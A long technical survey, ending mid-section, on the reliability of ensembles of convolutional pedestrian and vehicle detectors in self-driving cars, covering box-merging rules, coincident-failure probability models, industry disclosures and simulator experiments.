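# Reliability of ensembles of convolutional networks for detecting pedestrians and vehicles in self-driving cars

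## How several convolutional networks detect pedestrians and cars together

A self-driving car has to locate the pedestrians and other vehicles around it many times a second, and much of the data it uses comes from cameras. For about a decade, a standard tool for interpreting camera images has been the convolutional neural network, a program that learns from labelled images which visual patterns mark a person or a car. A network that outputs the position and class of each object in an image is called an object detector. Since any detector makes mistakes, engineers can run several on the same scene and combine their outputs. The group is called an ensemble, and each detector is a member. If the members differ by design and a voter combines their outputs, engineers call the ensemble an N-version system, after a practice in fault-tolerant software in which separate teams write several versions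 of the same program.

The value of an ensemble depends on how often its networks fail together. If two of three networks miss the same child at the same moment, an ensemble that decides by majority vote misses the child too.

### One frame through one detector

A camera frame reaches the detector as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first convolution layer slides small filters, typically three by three pixels, over this grid. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the pixels resemble the pattern in the weights, such as a vertical edge. The sums for all positions form a new grid, called a feature map, and the next layer applies its own filters to that map. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (Tomè, Monti and colleagues, 2015) examined networks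 in which early layers respond to edges and small details and later layers respond to complex shapes. Training sets the filters by adjusting the network's weights, up to hundreds of millions of them, until the outputs match the labels.

Most networks also shrink the feature maps from one stage to the next. The last map is commonly 32 times smaller than the image in each dimension, so a distant pedestrian 20 pixels tall covers less than one of its cells. Many detectors therefore use several maps of different resolutions to detect objects, but small figures remain harder to find than large ones.

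The detector also needs candidate boxes, which are regions that might contain an object. Scanning the whole frame with windows of several sizes discards no pedestrians but produces an enormous number of candidates. Tomè and colleagues report that a filter that needs little computation can cut that number by up to three orders of magnitude, but any person it drops never reaches the classifier. Their system ran the network on each remaining region. Later two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN run the convolution layers once over the whole frame and propose regions from the feature maps. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD predict boxes and classes directly for a fixed grid of positions.

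Each candidate box receives a score for every class. One box might get 0.90 for pedestrian, 0.02 for car and 0.08 for background, meaning anything outside the classes the detector looks for. (Some designs have no background score and treat a box as background if all its scores are low.) The software then applies a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it keeps this box as a pedestrian but discards a half-hidden person with a score of 0.45. A lower threshold would keep that person but also let through more lampposts and shadows. The score resembles a probability, but calibration must be measured separately to determine whether boxes scored 0.90 are correct 90% of the time.

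A detector usually draws several overlapping boxes around one pedestrian, and the last step removes the duplicates. The standard method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a fixed amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. When real objects stand side by side, the method can delete the box around one of them as a duplicate. *Weighted boxes fusion* (Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva, 2019) illustrates this with a photograph of racing horses, and the same can happen when two people cross a road together.

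### Counting errors

To decide whether a box marks a real object, evaluators compare it with a box drawn by a human annotator or a simulator. They measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of the same size are offset horizontally by one third of their width, they share two thirds of a box's area and cover four thirds, which gives an IoU of 0.5, the most common threshold for accepting a match. A detector makes a missed detection when it leaves a real object as background, and a false detection when it reports background as an object. A badly placed box can count as both, because it matches nothing and leaves the real object unmatched.

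Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. With TP for correct detections, FP for false ones and FN for missed ones:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a street scene contains 100 pedestrians and a detector reports 95 boxes, of which 90 are right. Its recall is 0.90 and its precision is about 0.95. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, has no clear meaning here because nobody can count the places where the detector rightly reported nothing. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) therefore leaves those places out and divides the number of correct detections by the total number of correct, false and missed ones.

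Precision and recall both change with the confidence threshold. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes. Some benchmarks compute it at an IoU of 0.5. The COCO benchmark, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, averages over ten IoU values from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives higher scores to tightly fitting boxes. Duplicate boxes can greatly reduce mAP because every surplus box counts as false. When Solovyev and colleagues switched off duplicate removal in one detector, its mAP fell from 0.49 to 0.17.

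Missed detections and false detections have different consequences. Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, tie recall to pedestrian safety, since the car may hit a person it has not detected, and precision mainly to comfort, since a phantom pedestrian causes needless braking. This division is slightly too simple, because braking hard for a phantom can also cause a rear-end collision. They also give braking distances of 10 metres at 30 km/h and 29 metres at 50 km/h, and propose testing detectors separately on people 10 to 20 metres and 30 to 50 metres away. Standard mAP accounts for neither the consequences of an error nor distance, so it counts a missed person just ahead of the car the same as one at the far end of the street.

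### Making the members differ

A network gives the same output each time it runs on the same image, so the members of an ensemble must differ from one another. The method that takes the least engineering effort is to train one architecture several times, starting from different random weights. The resulting networks have somewhat different filters and make somewhat different mistakes, and together they are called a deep ensemble. They still share an architecture and training images, so none has been trained on a kind of pedestrian that those images lack.

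Developers can also make the detectors differ by varying their training samples, hyperparameters (such as the learning rate) and other settings, according to *Consensus Focus for Object Detection and Minority Classes* (Valle Salgado, Li and colleagues, 2024). One detector might train mostly on night images and another on images of crowded crossings. Each would then have fewer images of other scenes to learn from, unless the developer can pay for more labelled data.

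A larger change is to combine different architectures. Nagao and Machida combined four convolutional detectors (YOLOv8n, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD) with RT-DETR, which is based on the transformer, a type of network that uses learned attention weights to relate distant parts of an image. All five received the same image. In a second arrangement, they used only YOLOv8n and varied its input, running it on the views from five cameras placed in a row on a simulated car, 30 centimetres apart. If a parked van hides a pedestrian from one camera, the pedestrian may be partly visible from the next, although 30 centimetres makes little difference when the person is far behind the van. Because the same network processes every view, if it misses a pedestrian in one view because of their appearance, it may well miss them in all five.

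In test-time augmentation, a single detector processes the original frame and an altered copy, such as a mirror image. The software then merges the two sets of boxes as if they came from two members of an ensemble.

### Merging the boxes

Each network in the ensemble produces its own list of boxes, and the merging software has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. Casado-García and Heras's *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection* introduces a procedure that needs only the finished boxes, so it works with any mixture of detectors. It puts all boxes into one list and groups those that have the same class label and overlap with an IoU above 0.5. A voting rule then decides which groups to keep, and non-maximum suppression reduces each remaining group to one box. Because boxes are grouped by class, if one network labels a person on a scooter as a pedestrian and another labels the same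 box as a motorcycle, the two detections go into separate groups and do not count toward the same vote.

The affirmative rule keeps a group if any member reported the object, the consensus rule if at least half of the members did, and the unanimous rule only if all of them did. Casado-García and Heras define consensus as more than half. With three members, the two definitions are equivalent because both require two votes. With two members, "at least half" requires only one vote, which makes consensus the same as the affirmative rule, while "more than half" requires both votes, which makes it the same as the unanimous rule.

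Weighted boxes fusion, the method of Solovyev and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no vote with arithmetic. The software sorts all boxes by confidence and takes them one at a time. A box that overlaps an existing cluster's fused box with an IoU above a threshold (0.55 worked well in their tests) joins that cluster, and any other box starts a new one. The fused box takes its coordinates from the average of its boxes, weighted by confidence. If T boxes have joined a cluster in an ensemble of N members, the final score is

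fused score = (sum of the T scores / T) × min(T, N) / N

The last factor lowers the score of objects that few members found.

Suppose an ensemble of three networks, A, B and C, processes an image of a street with one pedestrian and one road sign. A detects the pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.9 and B with a score of 0.6, while C misses the pedestrian. Only C misclassifies the road sign as a pedestrian, with a score of 0.55.

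| Merging method | Real pedestrian | Road sign |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | kept | kept (false detection) |
| Consensus | kept | dropped |
| Unanimous | dropped (missed detection) | dropped |
| Weighted boxes fusion | score 0.50 | score 0.18 |

For the pedestrian, the fusion formula averages 0.9 and 0.6 to get 0.75, then multiplies by two thirds for a final score of 0.5. For the sign, it multiplies 0.55 by one third, which gives about 0.18. If A places the left edge of the pedestrian's box at pixel 100 and B places it at pixel 110, the fused edge is at pixel 104, closer to A's because A's score is higher. A detection threshold of 0.4 then keeps the pedestrian and drops the sign, as the consensus rule does. A threshold of 0.6 drops the pedestrian as well, even though A and B each gave it a score of at least 0.6, so a threshold that suited the single detectors needs to be reset for the ensemble.

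Consensus does best in this example because the only detection reported by a single network is false. If C alone had detected a second, real pedestrian with a score of 0.55, the consensus rule would have dropped that detection too, because counting votes cannot distinguish a correct detection by one network from a false one.

Casado-García and Heras measured this trade-off on a detector for stomata, the pores of plant leaves, by merging its outputs for nine transformed versions of each image. The test images held about 17,800 pores. The original detector missed 1,239 of them and made 2,341 false detections. The affirmative rule reduced misses to 836 but raised false detections to 3,600. The unanimous rule reduced false detections to 589 but missed 5,567 pores, nearly a third of the total. The consensus rule made 1,551 false detections and missed 1,330 pores. The sizes of these effects do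 not carry over to traffic, because the test used one network on altered images of leaves, but the directions of the affirmative and unanimous effects follow from the rules themselves.

More refined formulas for merging boxes may not improve detection much. Roza (2020), in *Assessing Box Merging Strategies and Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Multimodel Object Detection*, weighted boxes by the network's estimate of their positional error instead of by confidence and found no significant improvement.

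### Reliability over a stated use

Reliability is the probability that a system produces no erroneous output over a stated use, such as an hour of driving in a given city by day and in dry weather. Engineers call the roads, speeds, weather and light for which they design a system its operational design domain. Nagao and Machida also define reliability by the absence of erroneous output, and they distinguish it from accuracy, which measures performance at the task. They allow for systems that discard doubtful outputs to avoid errors. That works for a photo archive, where a person can review the doubtful cases later. In a moving car, discarding a doubtful detection of a pedestrian means missing the pedestrian, unless the car responds to the doubt, for instance by slowing down.

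The leaf images show how poorly a benchmark score can reflect such a definition. The detector's mAP was 0.84 both before and after the consensus merge, even though the merge removed a third of the false detections and left 91 more pores undetected. In a car, accepting more missed objects in return for fewer false detections could be a bad tradeoff.

A detector that processes ten frames a second handles 36,000 frames in an hour. If 99.9% of them were free of error, 36 frames an hour would still contain an error. If these errors were scattered, most would do no harm, because the detector would identify the pedestrian correctly in the frames before and after, and the tracking software would fill the gap. At the same average error rate, 36 errors in a row on the same person would mean that the detector missed that person for more than three seconds.

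Si and colleagues propose a measure better suited to driving, called functional reliability. It combines precision, recall and IoU separately for each distance, with weights that balance safety against comfort. They limit it at first to pedestrians ahead of the car in urban areas, usually at speeds below 60 km/h, and to networks that do not change after training. They argue that each function needs its own measure because overlooking a person and overlooking a parking space are both software errors but have very different consequences. They leave the weights and the minimum IoU open. Because the measure is computed from a fixed set of test images, it is still a benchmark score and does not give the probability of an hour without error.

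The stated use also covers whether a person supervises the car. In driver assistance, which the industry calls Level 2, the driver has to take over when a function fails and so acts as one more detector. In driverless operation within a limited domain, called Level 4, no one fills that role, and the system must bring itself to a safe state. A rate of missed pedestrians that an attentive driver can make up for may therefore be intolerable in a driverless car. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi operator Waymo calls the gradual improvement of an assistance system into a driverless one "a false summit", though it has a commercial interest in that view.

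### Computing cost and cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of N similar members needs roughly N times the computation of one. If the processor runs them one after another, the result also takes longer, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in each tenth of a second of delay. Solovyev and colleagues recommend ensembles for uses that do not require real-time results. Their entry for the COCO benchmark combined seven networks and ran them on both the original images and mirrored copies. This raised mAP on the validation images from 52.1 for the best single network to 56.1, which is a large gain by benchmark standards but required more than ten times the computation. The fusion step takes about three times as long as standard non-maximum suppression.

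Car hardware has become much faster since Tomè and colleagues tested their pedestrian detector on a small 192-core board in 2015. According to Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025), its EyeQ6 High chip processes more than 1,000 frames a second with networks that label every pixel. In a car with ten cameras, each recording 30 frames a second, the chip could run about three such networks on every frame if it ran nothing else.

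An ensemble can save computation by sharing layers. A single set of convolution layers computes the feature maps, and several small output networks take them as input. This saves a lot of computation because the shared layers perform most of it, but it also makes the output networks much less independent of each other. If the shared layers discard all information about a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark wall, none of the output networks can detect the person.

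Distillation moves the extra computation from the car to the development centre. A large model or an ensemble (the teacher) labels images, and a smaller network (the student) learns from those labels. Casado-García and Heras did this with three detectors for tables in documents. When they retrained each one on labels produced by the consensus rule, the weakest detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.58 to 0.68, and the strongest two improved by less. The student can retain much of an ensemble's accuracy but not its redundancy, because the car has no second network's output to compare with the first.

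### What developers disclose

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes teacher models too large to run in the vehicle and smaller student models that run on board. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects. A vision-language model, trained on both images and text, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder turns the results of both into predictions and driving paths. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows the same layout. Waymo's post gives little detail. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported when it appeared that the company had revealed "a little more" of its method.

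By August 2026 Waymo was openly arguing for fewer, larger models instead of the older practice of using separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights. Those modules did different jobs, so they were never an ensemble of detectors checking the same object. The company does run what it calls an independent validation layer, which checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. How well this layer protects against a missed pedestrian depends on where its information about the scene comes from. In the account from 2025, the decoder that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them, which suggests that path generation and validation share at least some input. If a pedestrian is missing from that input, the validation layer could fail to catch the error.

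Mobileye comes closest to claiming an ensemble. It lists "diverse AI methods" and "overlapping algorithmic layers" among its forms of redundancy but doesn't specify which networks overlap on which objects. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a broader division between a channel that uses only cameras and one that uses only radar and lidar, each of which must build a full model of the surroundings. This provides redundancy between types of sensor, but the number of networks in the camera channel remains unspecified. The company also uses its camera technology in driver assistance products, where a human provides the backup.

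Tesla has moved in the opposite direction. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that, according to Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, a single network links perception, planning and control, which are all trained together. According to a speaker profile published with his June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, the system uses only cameras. The British developer Wayve also favours one large network over a separate one for each application, as its chief executive explains in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

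It is harder to establish whether these networks are still convolutional. *Tesla Perception Stack & Its Research Lineage*, a set of course notes from Deep Data Mining Learning, reconstructs Tesla's perception system from outside the company as convolutional layers followed by transformer layers, with several tasks sharing the same base. Waymo does not specify the type of network inside its sensor fusion encoder, and Mobileye does not specify the type behind its pixel labels. None of the four companies states in these accounts how many detectors examine the same camera image, or how often two detectors miss the same pedestrian. Researchers who want that last figure have to build ensembles from public detectors and count the shared errors.

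## Probability models of detectors failing at the same time

Once engineers know how often each detector fails and how often several fail together, they can calculate how often a vote among them will fail. Most of the formulas come from research on fault-tolerant software in the 1980s. The experiments behind them used ordinary programs or simple image classifiers, not pedestrian detectors. The models treat each input as a trial that each member of the ensemble either passes or fails. For a camera system, a trial can be one pedestrian in one frame, and a failure a missed detection.

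### Three members with independent errors

Suppose that each of three members misses a pedestrian with probability p, and that a miss by one member makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely. The errors are then independent. Under the consensus rule, the ensemble misses the pedestrian if two or three members do. Two particular members miss while the third detects with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. All three miss with probability p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

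F = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

At p = 0.01 this comes to 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298. A single member misses one pedestrian in 100, and the vote misses about one in 3,400.

Voting helps only when p is below 0.5. At p = 0.6, the vote fails with probability 0.65. A detector that performs well enough on average to be used in a car can still miss pedestrians this often in a particularly hard scene.

### Adding error dependence

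Detectors that learned from similar images probably share some of their errors, and the formula needs a term for that. Write P₁₂ for the probability that members 1 and 2 both miss, and P₁₂₃ for the probability that all three do. Whatever causes the errors,

F = P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃ − 2P₁₂₃

The last term corrects for the pedestrians that all three members miss, which the sum of the pairs counts three times instead of once. Machida uses this formula in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*. The formula is exact, but it requires test data on every pair and on all three members together.

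A shorter version uses one number, the error dependence α, which is the probability that a second member fails on an input given that the first has failed on it. If all members have the same p and all pairs the same α, two particular members miss together with probability αp. The model then assumes that the third member joins them with probability α again, so that all three miss with probability α²p. Substituting these gives

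F = p(3α − 2α²)

Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, attribute this model to Ege and colleagues. When α equals p, a first miss does not change the chance of a second, and the formula gives the independent result again. For members that each fail on 1% of pedestrians:

| α | Vote of three fails | Compared with one member |
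|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.000298 | 34 times less often |
| 0.1 | 0.0028 | 3.6 times less often |
| 0.3 | 0.0072 | 1.4 times less often |
| 0.5 | 0.0100 | equally often |
| 0.75 | 0.0113 | slightly more often |

At α = 0.5, a majority vote of three networks does no better than one network. The vote corrects member A when A misses a pedestrian and both others detect it, which happens with probability p(1 − α)². It wrongly overrules A when A detects the pedestrian and both others miss it, which happens with probability pα(1 − α). The two probabilities are equal at α = 0.5, and between 0.5 and 1 the vote adds more misses than it corrects. At α = 1, the members miss exactly the same pedestrians, so the vote is as good as any one of them.

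Real members differ in quality. Wen and Machida extended the formula to members with their own failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and a separate α for each pair, in the form that Wen and colleagues give:

F = α₁₂p₁ + α₁₃p₁ + α₂₃p₂ − 2α₁₂α₁₃p₁

Here α₁₂ is the probability that member 2 fails given that member 1 has. The first three terms are the probabilities that both members of each pair fail. The last term assumes that, once member 1 has failed, members 2 and 3 fail independently of each other. Suppose the members miss 1%, 2% and 3% of pedestrians, with α₁₂ = 0.3, α₁₃ = 0.4 and α₂₃ = 0.5. The vote then misses 1.46%, which is better than member 2 but worse than member 1, so the developer would do better to run member 1 alone.

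Machida found this pattern in an experiment on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. He combined a small convolutional network with two older kinds of classifier, a random forest and a support vector machine. The network misread 109 digits, and the other two misread 293 and 296. The table compares the number of digits on which the vote fails, according to his count of overlapping errors, with the number each formula predicts from his figures.

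| Calculation | Digits on which the vote fails |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 15 |
| Equal members with one α | 262 |
| Wen and Machida's formula | 215 |
| Counted overlaps | 193 |
| The convolutional network alone | 109 |

The assumption of independence is wrong by a factor of about 13. The vote corrected 20 of the network's errors, but on 104 other digits the network was right and both weaker classifiers were wrong. Machida's condition for a useful vote is that the corrected errors outnumber the cases where only the network is right, which developers can check on any labelled test set.

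When he combined three neural networks of different design, their error counts were closer, at 89, 109 and 155. In each pair, the weaker network shared just over half of the better one's errors, so α was close to the break-even point. His figures imply that the vote failed on 90 digits, one more than the best network. Recognizing digits is a much simpler task than finding people in a street, so his values of α cannot replace overlap measured on detectors. His results do show that the formula gives roughly the right answer when its assumptions roughly hold.

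### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), predates modern neural networks. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

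Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 127 such cases would be expected. The test statistic for this difference was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

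One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular Irvine program failed in all of those cases. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so α for this pair is 1 if the Virginia program comes first but only 0.35 if the Irvine program does. When two members fail at different rates, α therefore means little unless a paper states which one comes first. Machida avoids this ambiguity in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* by dividing the number of shared errors by the size of the smaller error set.

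Some of the shared faults came from the same mistaken idea. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these errors to the programmers' understanding of the mathematics and found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain them. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

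Knight and Leveson cautioned that their finding strictly applies only to this one problem, that the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and that most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. The finding shows that N-version programming can be much less reliable than independence predicts, not that the technique fails. Some supporters of the technique attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, call the dependence a robust result that several other experiments have reproduced, but add that a second, diverse program still made failure ten to a hundred times less likely on average. For a pair that fails only when both programs do, this corresponds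 to an α between 0.1 and 0.01.

### Why hard scenes cause shared failures

Two networks can fail on the same input because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee built a model on this idea in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They gave each input a number θ, the share of programs that would fail on it, out of all those a population of programmers might write. For detectors, θ is the share of networks that would miss a given pedestrian, out of all those a given training process could produce, for instance from different starting weights. θ might be near zero for a person ten metres ahead in daylight and 0.9 for someone half hidden behind a van at dusk.

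Now draw a frame at random and pick two members at random from that population. On a frame with difficulty θ, each misses with probability θ, and because the developer chose them separately, both miss with probability θ². Averaging over all frames gives

P(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that the members would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every frame is equally hard, so on average separately developed members fail together more often than that, even if no one copies anyone else's mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins, each of which shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

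The difference between 0.26 and 0.25 is small because the two conditions are similar. On a road, the variation in difficulty could be much larger. Suppose that 99% of frames are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.9:

| Event | Easy frames | Hard frames | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member misses | 0.1% | 90% | 1.00% |
| Two members both miss | 0.0001% | 81% | 0.81% |
| Three members all miss | almost never | 72.9% | 0.73% |
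| A vote of three fails | 0.0003% | 97.2% | 0.97% |

If misses were independent, two members would both miss on 0.01% of frames, but the true figure is 81 times higher. As a result, a vote among three networks does barely better than one network alone. The vote removes nearly all errors on the easy frames, where there were few to remove, and slightly increases errors on the hard frames, where most members are wrong.

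For the same frames, the α formula, p(3α − 2α²), gives 1.12% instead of 0.97%. Here α is 0.81, the chance that two members both miss divided by the chance that one does. The formula assumes that once two members have missed, the third also misses with probability 0.81. But a frame that two members miss is almost certainly a hard one, so the third misses with probability 0.9. The formula therefore underestimates how often all three fail and overestimates how often exactly two fail, which makes the total too high. Eckhardt and Lee made the same objection to an earlier model with a single correlation factor, arguing that the tendency to fail together varies from input to input and that one number is unlikely to capture it.

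Adding members does not help much either. With five networks, the vote in the example fails on 0.99% of frames, more often than with three. As the number of networks grows, the failure rate approaches 1%, the share of frames that more than half of the possible networks would miss. Eckhardt and Lee showed that this limit is general, and that an intermediate number of members can be best. In their model, adding members helps more when no input makes a majority of the possible programs fail. In one distribution they made up for illustration, 98.98% of inputs never cause a failure and none makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. Five programs then fail about a hundred times less often than one, but if failures were independent, the improvement would be more than a hundred thousand times. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion takes seventeen programs, instead of the five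 that would be enough if failures were independent.

### Members built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw all members from one population, so they all find the same frames hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let different members come from different development methods. If method A gives a frame difficulty θ_A and method B gives it θ_B, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

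P(both miss) = mean θ_A × mean θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the frames on which method A fails tend to be easier than average for method B, the two fail together less often than independent members would.

For example, suppose half of all frames are night scenes. Method A misses 1.8% of pedestrians at night and 0.2% by day, while method B misses 0.2% at night and 1.8% by day. Each misses 1% overall. Both miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.018 × 0.002 = 0.000036, about a third of the 0.0001 expected under independence.

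Two detectors would need opposite weaknesses in most of the situations where either is likely to fail. Training one mainly on night images and the other mainly on day images might achieve this for light. It would not help with pedestrians who are almost hidden behind a parked car or so far away that they cover only a few pixels, and in those cases the covariance is likely to be positive. A few such frames are enough to undo the gain. If each detector misses 90% of pedestrians in just one frame in a thousand, those frames alone add 0.00081 to the chance of a shared miss, more than twenty times the 0.000036. Using different sensors can also be an attempt to get opposite weaknesses, since radar and lidar do not depend on light as cameras do, but whether their errors are independent also has to be measured.

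Littlewood and Miller derived how best to divide members among methods for certain systems that work as long as one member does. For two-out-of-three systems, they found no simple best choice without relying on conditions that nobody can verify in practice. A developer who wants a majority vote therefore has good reason to try different methods but no rule for choosing them.

### Missed detections and false detections

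The formulas apply equally to false detections, if p is then the probability that a member reports a pedestrian where there is none. The affirmative rule trades fewer misses for more false detections, as it did on the leaf images, and α determines how good that trade is. Take three members that each miss 1% of pedestrians and report a phantom in 1% of empty scenes:

| Rule | Missed, α = 0.01 | False, α = 0.01 | Missed, α = 0.5 | False, α = 0.5 |
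|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 0.25% | 1.75% |
| Consensus | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Unanimous | 2.97% | 0.0001% | 1.75% | 0.25% |

With independent errors, the affirmative rule nearly eliminates misses but almost triples false detections. At α = 0.5, it still cuts misses to a quarter, while the majority vote (consensus rule) does not reduce them. The break-even point of 0.5 therefore applies only to the majority vote, and a developer who can tolerate more phantom braking may still gain from adding a second or third network even when α is high.

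α probably also differs between missed objects and false detections. Studies of character recognition from the 1990s, which Bloomfield and colleagues review, found that it matters whether ensemble members that fail together also give the same wrong answer. Two networks that both miss a pedestrian always do, because neither outputs a box. Two false boxes count as agreeing only if the merging software groups them together. Voting may therefore remove false detections better than it recovers missed pedestrians, even if the networks share as many hard scenes for one kind of error as for the other.

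### Where the assumptions break down

Eckhardt and Lee assume a perfect voter, and Wen and colleagues assume for simplicity that theirs never fails or comes under attack. In an ensemble of detectors, the voter is the software that matches and merges boxes, and it can make mistakes even when the detectors are correct. If two detectors find a pedestrian but their boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.45, software that requires 0.5 treats the boxes as two objects with one vote each, and the consensus rule drops both. If this happens with one pedestrian in a thousand, the ensemble misses at least 0.1% of pedestrians, over three times the 0.03% that the formula for independent errors gives at p = 0.01.

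The models also differ in how they treat disagreement. Wen and colleagues' system skips a decision when only two modules are running and they disagree, and their model does not count the skip as an error. At α = 0.5 and p = 0.01, such a pair is wrong on 0.5% of inputs and skips another 1%, while a vote of three is wrong on 1%. This helps explain how their two-version system could be rated more reliable than the three-version one. Eckhardt and Lee more cautiously count detected failures as failures, because a critical system may have no safe state to fall back on. For a car that slows down when its detectors disagree, a skip should count as a partial failure.

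A fixed p is harder to defend. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that a test in one environment does not predict a program's reliability in another. In the example with easy and hard frames, if the hard ones rise from 1% to 5% of the total, as they might on a rainy evening, a single member misses on 4.6% of frames and the vote fails on 4.9%. The vote was slightly better than one network in the original conditions but is now slightly worse, although none of the networks has changed. The two are equally reliable when hard frames make up about 1.4% of the total.

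Retraining, however, changes a network. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classifies internet sessions as harmless or as attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but of the 170,603 test sessions, it misclassified 784 that it had previously classified correctly. They warn that retraining can alter the correlations between ensemble members as well as the average score. If one detector's new errors are on pedestrians that another already misses, p can fall while α rises. Developers would have to measure α again after each update.

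The assumption that frames are separate trials fits driving worst. Eckhardt and Lee require successive inputs to be independent. Littlewood and colleagues consider this reasonable for the protection system of a nuclear reactor, where demands may come months apart. A car's camera captures frames a fraction of a second apart, so consecutive frames show the same pedestrian in nearly the same pose and light. Machida uses β for the probability that a model fails on a second, related input given that it has failed on the first. If frames were independent, β would equal p, and a detector with p = 0.01 would almost never miss the same person ten times in a row. With β = 0.95 at each step, it does so for about 0.6% of pedestrians. The ensemble's vote is also likely to fail repeatedly, because a scene that makes two members fail in one frame is likely to make them fail in the next.

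Littlewood and colleagues avoid the problem by treating a whole event as a single demand. For a car, one demand would be the entire approach to a pedestrian, and a failure would be detecting the person too late to stop. The same formulas then apply to encounters instead of frames, but with values of p and α specific to encounters, which cannot be estimated from benchmarks of separate images.

Eckhardt and Lee, as well as Littlewood and Miller, calculate the average probability that members drawn at random fail together. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, object that a user needs to know about the specific pair in use. This matters especially for cars, because a manufacturer may install the same networks in its whole fleet. If those networks fail on an unusual number of the same inputs, every vehicle has that weakness, even if the ensembles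 the company might have trained instead would be reliable on average.

The remaining option is to measure α, which takes little data when α is high and a great deal when it is low. If a second detector shares half of the first one's misses, a hundred recorded misses are enough to place α between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. But to show that two detectors fail independently when each misses one pedestrian in 10,000, testers would have to show that both miss the same person no more than once in 100 million encounters. Even with no shared misses, that takes about 300 million encounters for 95% confidence, a burden similar to the mileage needed to demonstrate a low crash rate directly. Butler and Finelli similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical systems require, no experiment can justify the assumption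 that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

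## Experiments on overlapping errors and voting

Researchers measure how often detectors fail together by running several of them on the same labelled scenes and comparing their errors object by object. Such counts are rare for traffic scenes, and some of the most detailed come from Nagao and Machida's experiments in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Other researchers have tested classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, on real images to see whether training networks differently makes their errors differ. In a third group of experiments, researchers let an ensemble steer a simulated car and count collisions.

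### Measuring coverage and certainty

Nagao and Machida drove a simulated car through one of CARLA's towns with five front cameras that each recorded 2,000 images. The simulator supplied the correct box for every object, and a detection counted as correct only if it overlapped that box with an IoU of at least 0.5. In the main experiment, all five detectors processed the images from the centre camera. One of the detectors, RT-DETR, is a transformer, so the full ensemble is not purely convolutional.

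For each image, they list every real object and every false detection made by any member. A member is wrong about an entry if it missed the real object or reported the false one. They then define two measures:

Cov_OD = 1 − average over images of (entries that all members got wrong / all entries)

Cer_OD = 1 − average over images of (entries that at least one member got wrong / all entries)

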